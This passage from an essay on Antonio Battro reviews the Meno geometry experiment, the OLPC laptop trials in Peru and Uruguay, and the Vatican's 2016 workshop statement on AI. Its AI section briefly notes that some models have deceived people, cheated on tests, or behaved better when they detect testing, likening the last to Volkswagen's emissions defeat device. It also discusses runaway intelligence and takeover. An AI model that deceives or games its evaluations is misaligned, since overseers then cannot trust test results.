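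The essay gives no figures on children who teach. The only experiment it describes involves a different kind of teaching, the geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy first doubles the side, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates leads him to the diagonal, which cuts the original square into two equal triangles. A square built on the diagonal contains four of these triangles, so it has twice the area. Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions.

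Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, including Battro and the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman, turned Socrates' lesson to a boy on doubling a square into a script of 50 questions (*From ancient Greece to modern education*, 2011). A teacher went through it with 58 high school and college students, one at a time, using pen and paper. When a student made exactly the same mistake as the boy, the teacher followed Socrates' reply, and otherwise skipped that branch. On 28 questions, every student answered as the boy had. Where he went wrong, most of them made the same error. The team then asked them to double a square of a different size, and almost half could not.

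The paper seems to overstate its case when it presents the agreement as one of the most striking demonstrations of universality across time and cultures. Many of the questions need simple arithmetic or lead towards a "yes", so disagreement would have been odd. The shared mistakes are more interesting, because the students could have given many other wrong answers. The experiment had no group that took an ordinary lesson, so the result doesn't show whether a textbook would have worked better.

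In *Homo docens* Battro called the 28 unanimous answers amazing, cited the paper, and mentioned that a digital version of the lesson was ready for the XO. He left out the students who failed afterwards, although the phrase "educational failure" appears in the paper's abstract and a teacher considering the program would have wanted to know. He was much franker with fellow academics in *Neurosciences and the human person*, where Battro (2012) called the failure "a complete surprise" and concluded that the Socratic method alone had "low pedagogical efficiency". The finding is also a reason not to rely on the click option to assess pupils, since a student could answer question after question correctly without having understood the lesson.

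The team went on to record brain activity during the lesson. For *The teaching and the learning brain* (2013), Holper, Goldin and colleagues fitted seventeen teacher–student pairs with sensors that shine near-infrared light through the scalp to estimate changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Students who could later double a new square showed less activity than those who couldn't, which Battro read as a sign of efficiency, a brain "doing more with less". He also reported that the successful students' activity tended to rise and fall with the teacher's, while in the other group the relation was negative.

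That's possible, but students who already found geometry easy would also have needed less effort, and would probably have passed the later test anyway. Seventeen pairs, split into two groups, are too few to decide between these explanations. Battro accepted that the claim about teacher and student moving together needed more evidence.

### The laptops in Peru

The best evidence on OLPC comes from Peru, which received about 902,000 XOs, more than any other country. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) studied 318 rural primary schools divided by lottery into two groups. In the schools that received laptops, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. After fifteen months, pupils were using computers far more at school and at home, but their scores in mathematics and language were no better. An earlier version of the paper (2012) reported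 some gains in general cognitive skills. Fifteen months is also a short time for a school to change how it teaches.

The longer study, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), deals with much of that objection. It followed another 531 schools from the same lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without. Within a year the programme schools had one XO for every pupil, so the study tested saturation, at least within each school. The researchers used national second-grade exams up to 2016 and tracked pupils' progress as far as university up to 2019. In 2013 they also surveyed pupils and teachers at 140 of the schools.

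| Outcome in Peru's long-run trial | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Second-grade mathematics | None found; a gain above 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely |
| Second-grade reading | None found; a gain above 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely |
| Pupils moving up a grade each year | Down 1 percentage point, from 86.9% |
| Pupils' skill with the XO | Up about 0.4 standard deviations |
| Pupils' skill with ordinary PCs | Up 0.17 standard deviations, only marginally significant |
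| Pupils' internet skills | None found |
| Pupils' general cognitive skills | No significant effect overall |
| Teachers' weekly computer use in class | Up 0.8 hours from 3.7, not significant |

A gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, so the trial rules out all but very small benefits on these exams. The tentative evidence of better cognitive skills in the 2012 paper did not hold up. The results on computer skills also weaken the case for digital intelligence. If pupils had been developing a general ability, one would expect four years with an XO to help them more on other computers.

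There is less reason to think the laptops did harm. The 2024 draft reported that 2.2 percentage points fewer pupils finished primary school on time, but this was no longer significant once the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect on completing primary or secondary school. The schools without the programme got some XOs from 2011 onwards, which could have hidden a benefit. But *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the early years, when the gap in access was widest.

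OLPC's defenders can fairly reply that Peru did not carry out the whole plan. Hardly any of the schools had internet access in 2009, and only about 18% had it ten years later. Only some pupils could take their laptops home. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training. Many more of them reported some training than teachers in the other schools did, but their digital skills were no better. Papert had insisted that the machine needed the right surroundings to succeed.

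Some evidence supports the reply about connectivity. Cueto and colleagues cite research on Peruvian schools that gained internet access, where test scores were 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five. The schools did not get access by lottery, so they may have differed in other ways, and a trial in Lima that gave children laptops with internet access at home found no short-term gain. The trials therefore leave open whether a programme with good connections and well-prepared teachers would work. They are strong evidence against the vaccine comparison, because a ministry should not rush to give everybody a vaccine that works only when everything around it goes well.

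### Plan Ceibal

Uruguay came closer to what Battro had in mind. In *OLPC Uruguay/Ceibal*, OLPC staff member Gomez Monroy (2008) describes Plan Ceibal handing out around 1,300 laptops a day, with a target of about 340,000 by the end of 2009. Technicians connected each school before the laptops arrived, and families could send broken ones for repair by post without paying for delivery. But training for classroom teachers began with just two four-hour sessions, which Gomez Monroy admitted was too little time for the material. One group disliked her short introduction to programming, the activity at the centre of Papert's vision, because they doubted its use in class.

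The whole country had laptops within about two years, so researchers have had to compare children who got them earlier or later, or at different ages, which is less reliable than assigning laptops by lottery. The economists Gioia de Melo, Alina Machado and Alfonso Miranda found no effect on mathematics or reading in the first two years. María Lucía Yanguas later compared age groups and found no effect on finishing secondary school or entering higher education, though there were signs that some students had moved from science and technology degrees to the social sciences.

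De María and Bartesaghi set out to show that the plan had improved education, but the studies of learning they reviewed were inconclusive, and their own evidence came partly from interviews with two officials. One was Ceibal's president, Leandro Folgar, who told them that giving every child a device was necessary but not sufficient. He mentioned usage of only 10% when the plan only handed out machines. Battro, who admired Ceibal more than any other programme, had been much more confident in 2010.

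The case for equal access is much stronger. Battro said that access to the digital world had been the privilege of a few and was now a right of all. Ceibal (2023) reports that the share of Uruguayan children aged 6 to 13 with access to a computer rose from 30% in 2007 to 90% in 2011. Some families would have bought a computer anyway as prices fell, but hardly that many in four years. One can value wider access without expecting better exam results. The cost still matters in poorer countries. Peru spent about $461 on each primary pupil in 2009, and one XO laptop cost roughly two-fifths of that, before repairs or training.

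The biographies don't describe what Battro did as a member of Fundación Ceibal. The foundation's *Promoting Research in Education and Technology 2015* (2017) dates its research centre to January 2014. By then Uruguay's primary schools had had their laptops for more than four years, so it was too late to set up the comparison group that a national trial would have needed.

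## The Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the 2016 statement on artificial intelligence

Battro promoted Plan Ceibal, Uruguay's laptop program, at the Vatican as well. In 2014 he contributed a chapter on it to a book on sustainability from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. By then he had edited several books for the Academy, mostly on education and the brain. In 2016 he took part in the Academy's work on artificial intelligence (AI).

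The Academy grew out of the Accademia dei Lincei, or Academy of Lynxes. Federico Cesi, a young Roman nobleman, founded the Lincei in 1603, and Galileo later joined. It closed after Cesi's death, according to the article *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002). Pius IX revived it in 1847, and Pius XI refounded it under its present name in 1936. The Vatican pays its expenses, but the academicians organise their own work.

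The Academy's members elect new ones for their scientific work and moral character, and the pope then appoints them. Up to eighty members serve for life. There are also a few honorary members and some who belong because of their post, such as the director of the Vatican Observatory. The Holy See describes the choice of members as non-sectarian, and the Academy's president in 2016, the microbiologist Werner Arber, was a Protestant.

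XPRIZE lists Battro as a member of the Academy, but neither it nor his other biographies give the year he was appointed. He was involved in the Academy's work by its November 2003 meeting on mind, brain and education, which led to *The Educated Brain*, but outsiders also attend such meetings, so this doesn't date his membership. According to the book's *Preface* (2009), John Paul II told the academicians that month that scientists studying the mind perceive a spiritual dimension that "transcends cerebral physiology". No experiment could settle that claim. Battro's best-known work for the Academy dealt with how people teach, which is easier to observe.

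### Teaching and poverty

Battro edited *Human Neuroplasticity and Education* (2011) with Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who studies reading, and the German brain researcher Wolf Singer. His own chapter was about *Homo docens*, an idea he returned to in November 2012 at an Academy working group on neuroscience and the human person. He began with the question that opens Plato's *Meno*, whether virtue can be taught, and presented teaching as "a unique feature of humanity".

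Whether only humans teach depends on what counts as teaching. Researchers who study animals often use a definition that Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed in 1992. Under it, an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only when an untrained animal is present, gains nothing immediate, and helps the other to learn sooner. Meerkats meet this definition. In 2006 Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported that adults bring dead scorpions to the youngest pups, then scorpions with the sting removed, and finally live ones.

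But the adults rely on the pups' begging calls, which change with age. When the researchers played recordings of older pups to a group with young ones, the adults brought more live prey. Nothing suggests that they work out what a particular pup has misunderstood, as Socrates does with the boy. Battro's claim would be easier to defend if he limited it to teaching like Socrates'. The working group as a whole was cautious. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Statement of the Working Group on Neurosciences and the Human Person* includes education's importance for the developing brain among its topics, but acknowledges that many of the participants' points "remained heavily debated".

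Battro edited *Bread and Brain* (2015), a book about education and poverty, with Ingo Potrykus, co-inventor of a rice enriched to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Battro's chapter is about a digital educational environment for poor populations. A ministry with little money may have to choose between computers and food, and the evidence for food is stronger. From 1969 to 1977, researchers in four Guatemalan villages offered young children either a nutritious gruel or a drink with no protein and few calories. In 2008 John Hoddinott and colleagues reported that men who had been offered the gruel before the age of three went on to earn about 46% more an hour. The study covered only four villages and women's pay did not rise, but the laptop trials in Peru have produced no comparable result.

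The last of these volumes, *Children and Sustainable Development* (2017), is about ecological education. Battro wrote a preface and was one of four editors. Another was Pierre Léna, whose French foundation, La main à la pâte, encourages schools to teach science through experiments, an approach close to Piaget's.

### The workshop and its signatories

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. On 30 November and 1 December the Academy held a workshop called "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence". According to Catholic Online's *That is an extremely important goal that has not been achieved yet* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke about progress towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Dehaene asked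 whether machines could be conscious.

Battro and Dehaene published the workshop's proceedings as *Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). "Children and Robots", which Battro wrote with Magela Fuzatti, takes up fewer than ten pages. The editors put it with the papers on the state of the art in AI and robotics. A separate group of papers dealt with whether machines could capture abilities thought to be special to the human brain, with education first on the list. Battro may have helped to organise the workshop, since it followed three earlier Academy meetings that had led to books he co-edited.

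Twenty people signed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016), though the list prints the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke twice. Half of them, including Battro, studied the brain, the mind or how children learn. Only four were mainly AI researchers, and two of those worked for companies, Hassabis at DeepMind and Yann LeCun at Facebook. Several others, including Dehaene, Singer, Léna and Mariano Sigman, had edited books or run experiments with Battro. No economist signed, although the group wrote about jobs.

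### Runaway intelligence

The signatories saw no evidence that a "run-away intelligence with a will of its own" was imminent. The idea of a runaway comes largely from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, and so on, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. LeCun told reporters at the workshop that a robot takeover was a philosophical question for now, because nobody had technology close to what it would require. The physicist Stephen Hawking also signed, although he had told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Both men could accept the claim about runaway intelligence because it covered only the near future.

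They also agreed that AI "remains far from human". The areas of current research they listed were language, learning from a single example, judging one's own confidence, conceiving goals and "program induction", which means working out a program from examples of what it should produce. One signatory, Josh Tenenbaum, had published a system the year before with Brenden Lake and Ruslan Salakhutdinov that combined two of these. The system, which handled only handwriting, could see a character once, infer the pen strokes that would produce it and draw convincing new versions.

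By late 2026 most of that list is out of date. The best AI systems hold long conversations, write large programs, pick up new tasks from an example or two and solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve. They are less reliable at judging their own confidence, and people still set most of their goals. The signatories also complained that AI lacked an "overarching mathematical framework", and it still largely does. Engineers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which abilities will appear.

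The sentence about runaway intelligence was reasonable in 2016, but it would need a serious argument now. AI does a growing share of the programming and research behind its successors, so the process Good described has at least partly begun, although people still direct it. Some models have deceived people or cheated during tests. That doesn't prove they have a will of their own, but researchers can no longer treat the question as remote.

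### Jobs, weapons and children

The signatories went further than their evidence when they stated that millions of jobs were already being lost to computerised devices, and that this was increasing inequality. In 2017 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots had eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs in the United States from 1990 to 2007. The estimate covers one kind of machine in one country, so it doesn't rule out millions worldwide. But new technology also creates jobs, and American unemployment was below 5% when the group met. The signatories worded their other economic worry, that companies controlling AI might not share the revenue fairly, as a prediction. They also warned that military AI could start a costly arms race.

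Their warning about children is the most relevant to Battro's career. They wrote that nobody knew how intelligent assistants would affect the developing brain, and that people might lose motivation in areas where AI was better than they were. Six years earlier, Battro had dismissed similar fears about early computer use. The two views are compatible, because a child who programs a Logo turtle has to think about the drawing, while a child who asks an assistant for an answer may not have to think at all. Still, the statement he signed called for more caution about assistants than he had shown about laptops.

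Hamsa Bastani and colleagues later tested a version of this worry with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with one that gave teacher-designed hints, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the books-only group in an exam without it. The students who received hints did far better than the books-only group in practice and about as well in the exam. The trial covered only a few lessons and did not measure brain development, so the larger question remains open.

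The evidence on motivation is mixed. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said one reason was that AI could not be beaten. Other professionals seem to have learned from AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than five million moves from professional games and found that players made better and more original choices after programs had surpassed them.

### Outside review and crash tests

The signatories gave scientists and engineers the main responsibility for making AI safe. They welcomed companies' own ethics boards and their support for non-profit groups that set standards. Two of them had a stake in this, because Hassabis had set up an ethics board at DeepMind and LeCun had helped start an industry forum with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. But the signatories also wanted boards from outside the industry to openly and repeatedly evaluate every AI technology, including military ones.

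Companies and governments have only partly followed this advice. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it within two weeks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires checks before some high-risk systems go on sale but exempts military systems.

The 2016 statement also drew attention to "value functions", the numerical scores that designers tell a system to maximise. For example, a video site's program that maximises viewing time may recommend whatever keeps people watching, whether or not it is true.

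Their most specific proposal was that passing ethical and safety tests "could become a prerequisite" for releasing AI software, as crash tests are for cars. One of their examples was a test for racial prejudice. Such a test is harder to design than a crash test, as shown earlier that year by an argument over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending.

Suppose a program of this kind assesses two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

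| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one as a similar person in group B. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, its designers can't make all these measures equal across the groups. Whoever sets the test has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and more careful measurement can't settle that.

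Some recent models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut emissions when it detected an official test. AI companies now test their leading models before releasing them, but they still mostly decide for themselves what counts as a pass.

### Battro's own views, and the Vatican since 2016

Apart from the paper on children and robots, Battro has said little publicly about AI on his own. The joint statement is poor evidence of his own views, because twenty people with different opinions agreed on the wording, and it doesn't show which parts he wrote or cared about most.

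Battro's idea of Nico's computer as an "intellectual prosthesis" suggests one way to think about AI in schools, though he does not seem to have applied it to AI himself. An AI assistant could serve as a prosthesis, for example by reading aloud to a pupil who can't see the page. But it can also write a pupil's essay, and for most pupils writing is the skill the teacher is trying to develop. A teacher would need to know what a particular child can't do before deciding whether the assistant is a prosthesis or a way to avoid learning.

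The Vatican has since given AI much more attention. Pope Francis appointed Hassabis to the Academy in 2024. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published a note on AI and human intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*. The note has official standing, whereas the Academy attributed the opinions in the workshop papers only to the participants. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it. On schools, it objects that many programs simply supply answers instead of prompting students to find them. Pope Leo XIV followed with *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. There is no evidence that Battro had a part in Hassabis's appointment or in either text.
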